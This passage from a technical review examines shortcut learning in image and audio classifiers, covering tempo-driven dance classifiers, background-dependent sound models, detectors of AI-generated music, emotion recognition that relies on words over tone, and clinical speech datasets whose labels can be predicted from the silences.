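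(1/N²) ‖S_v − S_l‖²

where N is the number of pictures in a batch, S_v holds the similarity between every two pictures according to the vision network, and S_l holds the similarity between the descriptions of their classes. The penalty is small when pictures are similar to the same degree as their descriptions. Implicit guidance uses no descriptions. Instead, the vision network's output passes through part of a language model, whose weights stay fixed, before reaching the final classifier.

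The researchers tested both methods on data with known shortcuts. One dataset contained faces labelled by gender, and in its training images nearly all the women were blonde and nearly all the men were not. In the waterbird dataset, most birds appeared against their usual background. The table shows accuracy on groups where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

| Training | Non-blonde women | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on water |
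|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 27.7% | 12.5% | 40.8% |
| Explicit guidance | 47.7% | 18.2% | 47.6% |
| Implicit guidance | 53.8% | 20.2% | 46.1% |

Both methods helped, and both shifted answers on conflict images from texture towards shape. But the networks still misclassified about four out of five waterbirds on land, so they continued to depend heavily on the background.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the meaning of the words. With only two classes, the target similarity is 1 for two pictures from the same class and one other number for two pictures from different classes, so the descriptions contribute only that number to the training. On the faces, overall accuracy was 61.3% with labels only and 72.1% with explicit guidance. Explicit guidance from a language model with random weights still gave 67.3%, preserving more than half of the gain. Implicit guidance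 reached 75.9%, and 70.9% after the researchers scrambled the language model's weights. Meaning seems to have mattered more in a task with ten classes, where random or mismatched descriptions made the network less accurate than labels alone.

### Error consistency

Two observers can be equally accurate and fail on entirely different pictures. Error consistency measures how far their failures coincide, beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance:

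κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A person and a model agree on a picture when both are right or both are wrong. Suppose each gets 80 of 100 pictures right. If their errors were unrelated, they would be expected to agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68% of pictures. If 12 of their 20 errors fall on the same pictures, both are wrong on 12 and both are right on 72, so they agree on 84%. Error consistency is then (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5. It would be 1 if all the errors coincided and 0 if they overlapped only as much as expected by chance.

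Wolff and colleagues give scores on a standard benchmark of 17 sets of altered pictures, including noisy images, sketches and silhouettes.

| Observer | Error consistency with people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Other people | 0.43 | 72% |
| ViT-22B | 0.26 | 80% |
| Open version of CLIP | 0.28 | 78% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 71% |
| Open version of CLIP, pictures at 64 pixels | 0.35 | 75% |
| Open version of CLIP, blurred pictures | 0.37 | 72% |

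Blurring closed more than half of the gap between CLIP and people. The researchers chose the amount of blur based on its results on this benchmark, so the improvement may be smaller on other pictures. On *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of altered pictures for models trained on web data, error consistency between models and people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45.

A very accurate model can't score well on error consistency. If a model makes no errors and people are right 72% of the time, observed and expected agreement are both 72%, so the score is zero. Part of the benefit of blurring may come from lowering CLIP's accuracy to the human level. The measure also records only whether each answer was right, so mistaking a cat for a dog counts the same as mistaking it for a clock.

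In the most recent study, *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models on 80 black silhouettes that ten people had classified in an earlier experiment.

| Observer | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9% | 0.49 |
| ResNet-50 | 73.8% | 0.32 |
| CLIP | 75.0% | 0.45 |
| SigLIP | 83.8% | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.59 |
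| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.7% | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82.3% | 0.44 |

Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than people, but only four of those matched people's consistency with each other. Newer models didn't always score higher, as the two versions of Claude Opus show. Such differences are uncertain because there were only 80 pictures, and scores between pairs of people also varied widely, from 0.15 to 0.81.

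ResNet-50's accuracy here is compatible with its earlier failures on silhouettes, because Athreya and Malladi classified its internal activity by comparing it with averages from other silhouettes. The network's own final layer never had that information. The chatbots answered directly, so their results are good evidence that recent models can recognise objects from an outline. But silhouettes contain no texture, so the test can't show whether these models would rely on shape or texture when the two conflict.

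### Whether shape bias predicts robustness

Geirhos and colleagues thought that a higher shape bias made networks more robust to noise, blur and other damage, but the variety of the stylised pictures could also explain their results. Comparisons of many models do find a link between shape bias and robustness. Across their 86 models, Doshi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between shape bias and accuracy on noisy pictures. The anagram score correlated more strongly with this accuracy (0.81), and also with whether a model relied on the object or on the background (0.76, compared with 0.32 for shape bias).

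But these models differ in design, size, training data and training method, any of which could affect both shape bias and robustness. The 86 models also include several sizes of the same design, so they provide less evidence than 86 independent models would. A correlation can help someone choose between models like those in the sample, but it doesn't show whether raising one model's shape bias would make it more robust.

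Kim and colleagues found that even the direction of a correlation can depend on which models one compares. They looked at accuracy on ordinary photographs. Among networks of different designs trained in the same way, those with a higher shape bias were more accurate. Among ResNet-50s trained in different ways, those with a higher shape bias were less accurate, as Gavrikov and Keuper had also found in 2024. A small invented example shows how both can be true:

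| Network | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Design A, training 1 | 20% | 76% |
| Design A, training 2 | 30% | 74% |
| Design A, training 3 | 40% | 72% |
| Design B, training 1 | 40% | 82% |
| Design B, training 2 | 50% | 80% |
| Design B, training 3 | 60% | 78% |

Across all six networks, shape bias and accuracy are positively correlated (0.38), because design B is more accurate and happens to have a higher shape bias. But within either design, changing the training to raise shape bias would lower accuracy.

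Experiments that change a single model are more informative about cause. When Wolff and colleagues blurred CLIP's test pictures, its shape bias rose from 60% to 96% while its accuracy on altered pictures fell from 78% to 72%. When Kim and colleagues stored the weights of ResNets with less and less precision, shape bias on the conflict images rose, but the networks became less accurate and worse at using both shape and texture. A higher shape bias is therefore not enough to make a model more robust.

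The simulated childhood is the best evidence that shape bias and robustness are linked. On severely degraded pictures, Lu and colleagues' network was about twice as accurate as an ordinary ResNet-50 when the damage was noise, blur or bad weather, and three to four times as accurate when it was a fault such as heavy compression. The change in contrast, which had contributed most to shape bias, also improved robustness the most. But deleting faint detail from the training pictures also trains a network on degraded pictures, which could make it more robust whether or not it learned to prefer shape.

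## Altering music, everyday sounds and tone of voice

Software can change a recording's tempo and pitch independently, and it can mix almost any sound with any background. Researchers have used such changes to test sound classifiers, much as they test image classifiers, and have found some that depend heavily on tempo, background sounds or narrow parts of the spectrum. A classifier of emotion in speech can often use the words instead of the tone of voice, and the words are just as meaningful.

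### A ballroom classifier and tempo

The ballroom classifier that Sturm suspected of being a "horse" sorts recordings into seven dances: cha cha, jive, quickstep, rumba, samba, tango and waltz. It was trained on 492 recordings from a collection of 698, each half a minute long, and labelled 190 of the other 206 correctly (92%). The collection's creators wanted programs to learn the repeated rhythmic pattern of each dance, such as the waltz's three beats to the bar.

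Sturm first worked out what information could reach the neural network. The system takes ten seconds of music, summarises the spectrum every five milliseconds, and measures how similar the music is to itself at each delay of up to four seconds. A steady beat produces peaks at the delays where it repeats. The network receives only these measurements, which preserve very little about melody, harmony or instruments. It could therefore use rhythm or tempo, but it couldn't identify a tango by its bandoneon, even though no other dance in the collection features one.

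To find out which, Sturm altered the test recordings in steps of 1%. He kept altering correctly labelled recordings until the classifier got them wrong, and wrongly labelled ones until it got them right. Tempo changes of at most 6% were enough to lower accuracy to chance (14.3%) or raise it to 100%. Pitch changes of up to 16% had little effect, as expected from the measurements the network receives.

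These results are evidence against rhythm recognition because a rhythm is a pattern of relative timing and accents. Playing a waltz 5% faster shortens every interval by the same proportion, so the waltz still has three beats to the bar and the same accents. A classifier that recognised the pattern should give the same answer at both speeds.

Searching for the change that alters each answer makes a classifier look more fragile than random changes would. Sturm also tested the classifier without such a search, by playing all 206 recordings at 32 tempos within 15% of the original. It still labelled 66% of the altered waltzes correctly, but it mislabelled most of the altered recordings of every other dance.

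Sturm then used sounds with almost no rhythm, each a single burst of noise repeated at a steady rate of between 50 and 260 times a minute. The classifier confidently assigned these sounds to different dances depending on the rate. Stressing every second, third or fourth burst seldom changed the label, and stressing every third didn't make "waltz" noticeably more likely. With real music, Sturm found narrow ranges of tempo in which the classifier gave several dances the same label. At 129 to 130.5 beats per minute, it labelled every cha cha, jive and tango in the test set "tango".

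Tempo alone also predicts many of the labels. Sturm built a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each test recording the label of the training recording closest to it in tempo. It did far better than chance but confused dances with similar tempos. When he halved the tempos of three dances and doubled those of three others, it did about as well as the neural network. But choosing which tempos to change requires knowing the dance, which is what the classifier is supposed to predict. Tempo could therefore explain the network's score only if the network had another cue to which tempos to halve or double.

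Another of Sturm's experiments suggests that the network used more than tempo. He generated 6,020 random rhythms using typical jive instruments and tempos. The network labelled 447 of them with maximum confidence, 128 as "jive", 122 as "waltz", 79 as "tango" and the rest as other dances. The tempos ranged only from 168 to 176 beats per minute, so a classifier that used only tempo would have given more consistent labels. The network wasn't responding to the dances' usual rhythms either, since Sturm could hear hardly any resemblance to them in these patterns.

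Tempo is reasonable evidence about a dance, but a classifier that changes its answer when a cha cha speeds up by 3% gives it far too much weight. The World Sport Dance Federation sets tempos for competitions, which might suggest that tempo is part of what makes a dance a tango. Sturm replies that these rules govern competitions, not musical style, and that several recordings in the collection break them. The rules also don't separate all the dances, since they allow 120 to 128 beats per minute for the cha cha and 124 to 132 for the tango.

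As with the coughs added to "happy" speech, the wrong system can have the higher accuracy. Sturm imagines a classifier that recognises every waltz by its three beats and guesses among the other six dances. Its average accuracy across the seven dances would be (1 + 6 × 1/6)/7, or about 29%. That is far below the network's score, even though the classifier would recognise at least one rhythm.

### Frequencies that determine a label

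Changing the tempo affects a whole recording. Kelly and Chockler (2026), in *I Guess That's Why They Call it the Blues*, instead looked for the particular frequencies that determine a label. Any clip is a sum of steady tones, and a typical 30-second clip in their tests contains about 240,000 of them. Their program, FreqReX, needs only the model's answers:

1. It deletes different groups of frequencies and ranks the frequencies by how much the label seems to depend on them.
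2. Starting from silence, it adds frequencies in order of rank until the model returns the original label. These frequencies are "sufficient".
3. It continues until deleting the chosen frequencies from the original clip would also change the label. The set is then "necessary" as well.

The tests covered five models that classify music into ten genres and three that classify the emotion in singing. The genre models often needed very little of the sound. The set of frequencies sufficient for classification averaged between 0.1% and 2.2% of the total for classical music, depending on the model, and between 11% and 40% for rock. Although their designs differed, the five models tended to depend on similar frequencies within each genre, which suggests that the training recordings strongly influenced what the models learned.

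Kelly and Chockler then added together the sufficient sets from many clips of the same genre. Three of the five models still labelled the sum of 99 classical sets "classical", although the result doesn't sound like any genre to a person. This is good evidence that the label covers different sounds for these models than for people. As with the frequencies that triggered "zebra" in image networks, it is weaker evidence about how the models classify intact clips, where they may use more of the sound.

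In a further test, the researchers changed the strength of the most influential frequencies in the full clip. Changing a single frequency changed the label in 18% to 58% of cases for the genre models and 9% to 79% for the emotion models. The 58% in the paper's abstract is therefore the result for the most easily changed genre model. Changing up to 1,000 frequencies, or 0.4% of the total, changed the label in 48% to 82% of cases for genre and 75% to 99% for emotion.

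Some changes confined to short stretches of a clip were too faint to hear, including one that changed a model's answer from "calm" to "sad". Saving the clip as an ordinary audio file erases many of these changes, because the format rounds the values. They are still evidence about the models, since a change nobody can hear can't alter a song's emotion. But they show how easily an answer changes, and a model whose answers change easily could still get most of its evidence from musically relevant sounds. So Kelly and Chockler's conclusion that none of the models appears to use relevant musical knowledge is too strong.

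### Swapped backgrounds

Sounds in a recording overlap, so separating a dog's bark from traffic noise is harder than cutting a bird out of a photograph. Mixing sounds is easy, however. In *SpurAudio*, Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem (2026) combined sounds such as coughs and pig noises with unrelated backgrounds such as church bells and sirens. They paired each type of main sound with four types of background and made the background 8 decibels quieter than the main sound, a typical difference in everyday surroundings. Annotators removed mixtures in which, for example, the background was inaudible or drowned out the main sound, leaving about 16,400 of the 50,100 mixtures.

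The benchmark tests few-shot classification, in which a classifier learns a new category from one or five labelled examples. In the matched condition, the test clips have the same backgrounds as the examples of their own category. In the swapped condition, their backgrounds may match those of another category's examples. For instance, if the cough examples have church bells in the background and the pig examples have sirens, a swapped test clip might contain a cough with a siren.

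Abu Ayoub and colleagues tested four large audio models with fixed weights, as well as small networks trained on the mixtures. The large models turn each clip into a list of numbers, and a separate method uses the labelled examples to classify that list. The table gives accuracy with five examples for two such methods. "Class average" assigns a clip to the category whose examples are closest on average. "Label propagation" processes all the test clips together and spreads labels between similar ones.

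| Audio model | Class average, matched | Class average, swapped | Label propagation, matched | Label propagation, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAP | 95.3% | 87.0% | 97.4% | 95.7% |
| AST | 95.9% | 87.4% | 97.6% | 95.1% |
| AudioMAE | 93.1% | 80.0% | 97.5% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 94.7% | 85.0% | 98.2% | 96.7% |

Across all eleven classification methods, swapping the backgrounds lowered the large models' accuracy by 1.5 to 18.6 percentage points. They still classified at least 75% of the swapped clips correctly, so the main sound usually outweighed the background. Several methods were also tested on clips with no background. Their accuracy was between the matched and swapped scores, so a matching background raised accuracy and a misleading one lowered it.

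More examples sometimes increased the dependence on backgrounds. For a small network using class averages, the loss from swapping backgrounds rose from 2.3 points with one example to 10.8 with five. Abu Ayoub and colleagues suggest that extra examples with the same backgrounds strengthen the association between background and label.

The large effect of the classification method is the most useful result, because it means that a model's internal activity may separate the sounds well even when its final answers depend on the background. The reason for this effect is less certain. The researchers argue that backgrounds mostly change the length of a clip's vector (the list of numbers that represents it) and not its direction, so methods that ignore length should be more robust. But one method that compares only directions lost 8.7 to 12.2 points on the large models, about as much as class averages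 did. Label propagation may do better for another reason, such as its access to all the test clips at once, which a classifier labeling a single new recording wouldn't have.

### Detecting AI-generated music

The label "AI-generated" describes where a piece of music came from, and the music may sound no different from a human performance. A technical trace of the generation process can therefore be better evidence than the melody or style, but such a trace may be easy to remove.

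Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025), in *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, trained a small convolutional network to detect such traces. Many music generators first compose in a compressed code, then use a decoder to turn it into sound. The researchers compressed 25,000 human-made tracks and rebuilt them with nine versions of such decoders, saving each copy at the same quality setting as the original. Every real track had artificial copies with the same music, so the network could not use genre or file format as a shortcut. It reached 99.8% accuracy and also detected 99.9% of snippets of music generated from text prompts.

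They then made a simple edit, shifting the pitch of the test music by up to two semitones. The network detected only 1% to 3% of the copies made with two families of decoder, Encodec and DAC. It still detected over 96% of the copies made with the other two types, so the failure depended on the particular trace. It also still classified more than 99% of the real tracks as real. Afchar and colleagues infer that the network detected traces of known decoders and classified any track without them as real. As this explanation predicts, networks trained on one family of decoder had close to 0% accuracy on most other families. Further training on altered music or new decoders restored the accuracy, but only for changes that the developers had anticipated.

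Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*, describe a later detector that uses a single known artefact. Many decoders enlarge the compressed code by transposed convolution, which leaves small peaks of energy at regular frequencies. The decoder's design determines where the peaks lie, regardless of the music it was trained on. The detector averages the spectrum over time, subtracts a smooth baseline to isolate the peaks, and classifies the result with a weighted sum. It exceeded 99% accuracy with no information about melody, rhythm or lyrics.

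Playing a track faster or slower multiplies every frequency by the same factor, which moves the peaks away from the frequencies the detector relies on. Dugelay and colleagues measured the effect using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a detector catches most of the generated tracks and raises few false alarms. Random speed changes lowered F1 from at least 0.997 to between 0.004 and 0.021 on music from three commercial generators. The detector's AUC was still 0.75 to 0.89, so it usually scored generated tracks higher than real ones, but nearly all the scores fell below the threshold for an alarm.

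To solve this, they plotted the spectrum on a logarithmic scale, where a change of speed moves the whole pattern sideways without altering its shape. The new detector slides one learned template along the scale to find the best match. After training on music at various speeds, it reached an F1 of 0.986 on altered tracks from the generator Suno v5. Pitch shifting still reduced its F1 to 0.28 on tracks from the same generator, and the detector needs retraining for each new generator.

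The artefact differs from the background hum in the earlier dog and cat example because the decoder causes it, so it is good evidence that a decoder produced the sound. But sound produced by a decoder is not quite what people mean by "AI-generated music". All the artificial tracks in Afchar and colleagues' training data were copies of human performances. A detector trained this way would presumably flag a human recording that somebody had only compressed with the same software, and miss a machine-composed song performed by a human band.

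### Speech at different time scales

Cutting a picture into tiles separates local shape from global shape. Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel (2022) used a similar method on speech in *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition*. They cut recordings into windows of different lengths, altered each window and joined the results. They then measured how many words several speech recognisers got wrong and compared the pattern with published results from people. These recognisers transcribe speech instead of choosing from a short list of labels, but we can still ask which parts of the sound they use.

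Several alterations affected people and recognisers in similar ways. When speech is cut into windows of 5 to 50 milliseconds and each window is played backwards, people understand it perfectly, and they still partly understand it with windows longer than 100 milliseconds. The recognisers' errors changed with window length in nearly the same way. Shuffling the sound within each window did more damage, and the recognisers could not recognise speech with windows of about 2 milliseconds. People and recognisers also coped with moderate stretching and compression, but had more trouble with compression.

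Adolfi and colleagues point out that such similarities may only reflect where the information lies in the signal, since any system that uses that information will fail when an alteration destroys it. The recognisers therefore needn't process speech as people do. Covering parts of the speech with noise or replacing them with silence produced more varied results. A transformer that processed the raw waveform resembled people most closely, though not exactly.

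The clearest difference between people and speech recognisers came from a manipulation called repackaging. People struggle to understand speech compressed to about a third of its length. They understand much more when the same compressed speech is cut into short pieces with silences between them, even though the silences add no information about the words. They do best when the silences restore the original overall pace. Every recogniser did worse as the silences grew longer, at every window length and degree of compression tested.

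One explanation is that the human brain processes speech in stretches of roughly a syllable and needs time between them. Adolfi and colleagues argue that recognisers would need a different design, not just different training, to show the same recovery. They didn't train any recogniser on repackaged speech, so their experiment doesn't test this claim. The comparison with people also depends on judging the shapes of curves from separate studies. The results are still strong evidence that the recognisers available in 2022 used the timing of speech differently from people, even though they transcribed ordinary speech well.

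### Words against tone of voice

When a person says "I'm furious" in an angry voice, both the words and the tone indicate anger. A classifier that uses only the words is taking a shortcut if its users want it to recognise how people sound, and it will fail when someone says "wonderful" sarcastically. It is not relying on a surface statistic, though, because the meaning of a sentence is at least as abstract as its tone.

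Combei (2025), in *On the Contribution of Lexical Features to Speech Emotion Recognition*, measured how well words alone predict emotion labels in MELD, a set of dialogue from the television series *Friends*. One classifier received features from a speech model. The other received only automatic transcripts, processed by a language model. Their F1 scores, weighted by how common each emotion is, were 49.3% for the speech features and 51.5% for the transcripts. With human transcripts, the transcript classifier reached 60.9%.

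The comparison probably understates the role of words, because features from a speech model can contain information about words as well as tone. The result also depends on the dataset. As Combei notes, words can't help in collections such as RAVDESS, where actors say the same sentences in every emotion. The MELD result makes a high score on that dataset weak evidence of sensitivity to tone, but it doesn't show that any particular classifier ignores tone.

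Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, tested this dependence in audio language models, which accept speech and answer questions about it. Their benchmark, LISTEN, has 7,939 questions in four conditions:

- **Neutral words.** Actors say sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" in different emotional tones.
- **Matching cues.** The words and the tone express the same emotion.
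- **Conflicting cues.** The words and the tone disagree, mostly in sarcastic lines from television.
- **No words.** The speaker laughs, sighs or makes another sound.

The table compares five models with a baseline that always gives the most common answer. In each condition with words, the models received the speech either alone or with a written transcript.

| Condition | Most common answer | Models, speech only | Models, speech and transcript |
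|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral words | 16.9% | 16.5–34.9% | 15.2–41.7% |
| Matching cues | 26.5% | 30.7–42.4% | 36.0–43.1% |
| Conflicting cues | 39.0% | 35.8–38.5% | 36.0–42.6% |
| No words | 32.6% | 15.7–22.7% | |

When the spoken words were neutral, the models answered "neutral" far too often. Adding the transcript gave them no new information, yet it reduced Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy from 34.0% to 19.8%. This is the best evidence in the study that words can override tone. But the transcript raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 34.9% to 41.7%.

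Chen and colleagues conclude that the models "transcribe" more than they "listen". The results with conflicting cues only partly support this. Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly answered with emotions such as happiness or surprise when it read the sarcastic lines, but often answered "ridicule" or "frustration" when it heard them. It evidently used something in the voice, even if it couldn't name the emotion precisely. The accuracies also don't measure how many of the wrong answers matched the words, which one would need to know to calculate a counterpart to shape bias.

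The poor results on laughs and sighs suggest that at least part of the models' difficulty is weak recognition of emotional sounds, rather than a preference for words. These sounds contained no words, yet the models did worse than they would have by always giving the most common answer. The accuracies are for five models from 2025 or earlier, which newer ones have since replaced.

### When training on words makes tone harder to recognise

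In *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume*, Tonmoy (2026) found that additional speech data can make a model worse at recognising emotion. The model learned to match sounds with captions, much as CLIP matches pictures with captions. After Tonmoy added a large set of spoken words and read speech to the training data, the model's accuracy at identifying single spoken words rose from 13.3% to 89.4%, but its accuracy at identifying emotions in RAVDESS fell from 34.8% to 21.1%. The model received no further training for either task.

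Two further training sets helped find the reason. One contained 7,442 clips of actors saying twelve fixed sentences in six emotions. The other contained 29,428 varied clips whose captions all mentioned a vocal emotion or a sound such as laughter. One of these clips, for example, was of a man yelling with ducks in the background.

| Further training | Spoken words | Emotions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 21.1% |
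| Actors saying fixed sentences | 84.5% | 50.8% |
| Varied clips with emotional captions | 92.9% | 21.0% |

The smaller set more than doubled the model's accuracy on emotions, so the model had enough capacity to represent both words and tone. The larger set had no effect, even though its captions named what the model was supposed to learn.

Tonmoy attributes this to the wrong captions that the model has to reject during training. For the man among the ducks, it can reject almost every other caption by detecting the ducks. For an actor saying "Don't forget a jacket" angrily, many of the wrong captions contain the same sentence with another emotion, so the model has to use the tone. In random groups of 128 clips, 55.6% of the captions in the actors' set had an exact duplicate, compared with 3.8% in the varied set. This resembles the earlier experiments in which networks did not use complex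 cues because a simple one separated the classes. Here, however, the sufficient cue could be a word or a recognisable event.

The actors' clips also resemble those in RAVDESS, since both are acted speech, which could explain some of their advantage. Tonmoy therefore kept the audio of the varied set but replaced its captions with a much smaller range that differed only in emotion. Accuracy on emotions rose by an average of 8.9 points over three training runs, and by less on speech that wasn't acted. Grouping clips with similar scenes but keeping their original captions did not help. Because the audio was the same, the gain is strong evidence that the choice of captions affected whether the model learned to use tone. However, the model became less accurate at identifying spoken words.

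## Speech datasets that can be classified without the speech

In some speech datasets, a classifier can predict the label from the pauses, when nobody is speaking. This casts doubt on published accuracies for detecting Alzheimer's disease, speech disorders and synthetic voices, because part of that accuracy may come from the room or the microphone. The problem differs from that of an emotion classifier that follows the words and ignores the tone of voice, because that classifier is still responding to the speaker.

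### Deleting the speech

Researchers check a dataset for this problem by deleting the signal that is supposed to carry the label:

1. They mark when someone is speaking, using a timed transcript or a voice activity detector, a program that estimates whether each moment contains speech.
2. They delete the speech and join up what is left.
3. They train a new classifier on the remainder with the original labels, and test it on people who weren't in its training data.
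4. They compare its score with chance and with the score of a classifier trained on the full recordings.

If the new classifier beats chance, something besides the deleted speech predicts the label. The test has to use people who weren't in the training data, since the classifier could otherwise match the background hum in one person's recordings to that person's diagnosis. Chance can be higher than 50%. If 63% of the people in a dataset are patients, a program that always answers "patient" is right 63% of the time.

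Medical speech datasets are especially likely to be classifiable without the speech. According to *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024), researchers commonly record patients and healthy volunteers in different rooms or under different conditions.

### Alzheimer's disease in the Pitt recordings

The Pitt corpus, a collection from the 1980s, is the largest public dataset for detecting Alzheimer's disease from speech. In its recordings, people with probable or possible Alzheimer's and healthy older people describe the same picture. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, trained classifiers on different parts of these recordings and of a similar Mandarin collection. They started from wav2vec 2.0, a network already trained on large amounts of unlabelled speech. They then repeated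 the training after suppressing steady background noise and evening out the volume.

| Recordings | Full recording | Participant's speech only | Silence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitt, original | 97.2% | 90.3% | 98.9% |
| Pitt, cleaned | 82.0% | 77.4% | 63.1% |
| Mandarin, original | 81.0% | 73.5% | 57.3% |
| Mandarin, cleaned | 80.7% | 74.8% | 58.8% |

About 63% of the Pitt participants were patients and about 59% of the Mandarin participants were healthy, so all the silence scores except the first are roughly what always guessing the larger group would give. Because cleaning doesn't change how long anyone pauses, the fall from 98.9% to 63.1% is strong evidence that the classifier was using the background noise or the recording level. The cleaning hardly affected the Mandarin results, so it probably didn't destroy much useful information about speech.

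Liu and colleagues also trained a classifier on the participants' speech alone and tested it on the interviewers' speech, labelled with the participant's diagnosis. It was right 83.1% of the time. Interviewers may talk differently to people with dementia, but accuracy in the same experiment on the Mandarin recordings was only 64.1%, which makes the recording conditions a likelier explanation. Unlike the silence result, this experiment suggests that a classifier trained on speech had learned the recording conditions too.

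The organisers of a 2021 competition had already released ADReSSo, a cleaned selection of the Pitt recordings. Liu and colleagues classified its recordings with 61.3% accuracy from the silences and treated it as a normal dataset for comparison. But ADReSSo has nearly equal numbers of patients and controls, so 61.3% is probably above chance. *The Unreliability of Acoustic Systems in Alzheimer's Speech Datasets* (2024) reports an average AUC of up to 0.66 from the non-speech parts, which supports this. One likely cause is file compression. Sixteen of the healthy participants' recordings, and none of the patients', used a constant bit rate, and these files had a different level of background noise from the rest.

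The same study reached an AUC of 0.75 on the non-speech parts of a Spanish dataset from Chile. More than half of the healthy participants' recordings used a compression format that none of the patients' recordings used. The researchers concluded that their excellent earlier results on Alzheimer's detection were probably due in part to such differences.

### Five clinical datasets

Jouaiti and Ma ran the audit on five more datasets. TORGO contains recordings of people with dysarthria, which is difficulty controlling the muscles used for speech, and DAIC-WOZ contains interviews with depressed and non-depressed people. NeuroVoz and MDVR-KCL cover Parkinson's disease. Everyone in UCLASS stutters, so the classifiers had to identify where each recording took place instead.

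They described each recording in three ways: 6,373 acoustic measurements (ComParE), a set of 88 (eGeMAPS), and the internal activity of wav2vec 2.0. Each cell gives the F1 score from the full recording, then from silence.

| Dataset | ComParE | eGeMAPS | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | 0.72 / 0.82 | 0.82 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.90 |
| DAIC-WOZ | 0.66 / 0.67 | 0.75 / 0.66 | 0.74 / 0.74 |
| NeuroVoz | 0.72 / 0.71 | 0.69 / 0.68 | 0.75 / 0.65 |
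| MDVR-KCL | 0.87 / 0.52 | 0.74 / 0.59 | 0.74 / 0.46 |
| UCLASS (place) | 0.76 / 0.83 | 0.68 / 0.71 | 0.85 / 0.89 |

With every set of features, classifiers scored better on the silent parts of TORGO's recordings than on the full recordings. *On using the UA-Speech and TORGO databases* (Schu, Janbakhshi and Kodrasi, 2022) similarly found that most leading dysarthria classifiers did as well on the non-speech parts of both datasets as on the speech, or much better.

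In MDVR-KCL, by contrast, the silences were nearly useless for classification, so the speech evidently contributed most of the information. The UCLASS result confirms that silence can reveal where someone made a recording, but it does not show whether a stuttering detector would use it.

The depression scores are weak evidence, because neither the full recordings nor the silences gave results much better than always answering "not depressed" would. About 76% of the people in DAIC-WOZ were not depressed, so always giving that answer would produce a weighted F1, the score used here, of about 0.66.

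All of these comparisons are uncertain because the datasets have few speakers. TORGO has 15 and MDVR-KCL has 37, and Jouaiti and Ma tested on about a fifth of each, or three and seven people. With so few, one unusual voice or noisy room can change a score considerably. That may be why removing noise from the MDVR-KCL silences raised the ComParE score from 0.52 to 0.87, although one would expect it to remove information.

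### What else the silences may contain

A voice activity detector can mistake speech for silence, presumably more easily when the speech is faint or slurred. Jouaiti and Ma's detector initially labelled a moment as speech only if it estimated at least an 80% probability of speech, so some disordered speech may have stayed in the "silence". The Alzheimer's study used a 50% threshold and found that its detector rarely missed speech. People had also marked every pause in its Spanish recordings, and using their annotations instead of the detector gave nearly the same results, so missed speech can't explain the AUC of 0.75.

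Pauses can also be symptoms, since someone with dementia may stop to search for a word, and people with Parkinson's disease may breathe differently between phrases. Joining the silent segments hides the length of each pause, but doesn't remove breaths or necessarily disguise the total amount of silence. *XPPG-PCA* (2025), a study of automatic ratings of speech severity, notes that estimates of background noise can track recording conditions but also severity, because disordered speech distributes its energy differently. An above-chance score from silence is a reason to look for a confound, and experiments such as Liu and colleagues' noise removal help to establish whether there is one.

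A dataset can still have confounds even if a classifier scores no better than chance once the speech is deleted. A difference between microphones may be more noticeable when someone is speaking, and some confounds are in the voice itself. In *Demographic Confounding in Voice-Based Parkinson Disease Screening*, Shukla, Naliyatthaliyazchayil and colleagues studied a public collection of voices in which the patients were generally older than the healthy volunteers. Voices change with age, so a classifier could separate the groups by age without detecting the disease. Deleting the speech would also delete these signs of age, so the test would miss the shortcut.

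Age alone, with the audio discarded, gave an AUC of 0.875 for Parkinson's disease, compared with 0.843 for a large network trained on the recordings. Among people aged 60 to 80, the network reached 0.787 and age only 0.568, so the recordings did contain information beyond age. Some of that information could have come from the recording site, because all the Canadians in the sample were patients. With only Americans aged 60 to 80, the network's AUC was 0.726, still well above chance but much lower than the original 0.843.

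### From a usable cue to one the model uses

Classifiers don't always use an available cue. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026), researchers planted five misleading correlations in audio datasets, and the classifiers learned only four of them as shortcuts. To find out whether a trained classifier depends on silence, one has to change the silence in its test recordings and leave the speech as it is.

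The most direct work on this question concerns synthetic speech. ASVspoof is a series of competitions whose datasets researchers use to train and compare fake-voice detectors. Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) noticed in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* that real recordings in the 2019 dataset tended to have longer silences at the beginning and end. Speech synthesisers usually produce no such silences, partly because their developers trim them from the training recordings.

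Müller and colleagues trained a small network to detect fake speech using only the length of the silence before the first word. Its equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where a detector mislabels equal shares of real and fake recordings, was 15.1%. Guessing would give 50%. Three larger networks given the full recordings had equal error rates between 5.9% and 8.3%. After the researchers trimmed the silence from both the training and test recordings, those rates rose to 26% or 27%, worse than the network that used only the length of the silence.

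In another test, they trained one of the larger networks on the original recordings and trimmed the silence from only the test recordings. Its error rate rose from 7.4% to 35.3%, so this network depended on the silence. Unfamiliarity with trimmed recordings explains at most part of the increase, because networks of the same design trained on trimmed recordings still had an error rate of 27%.

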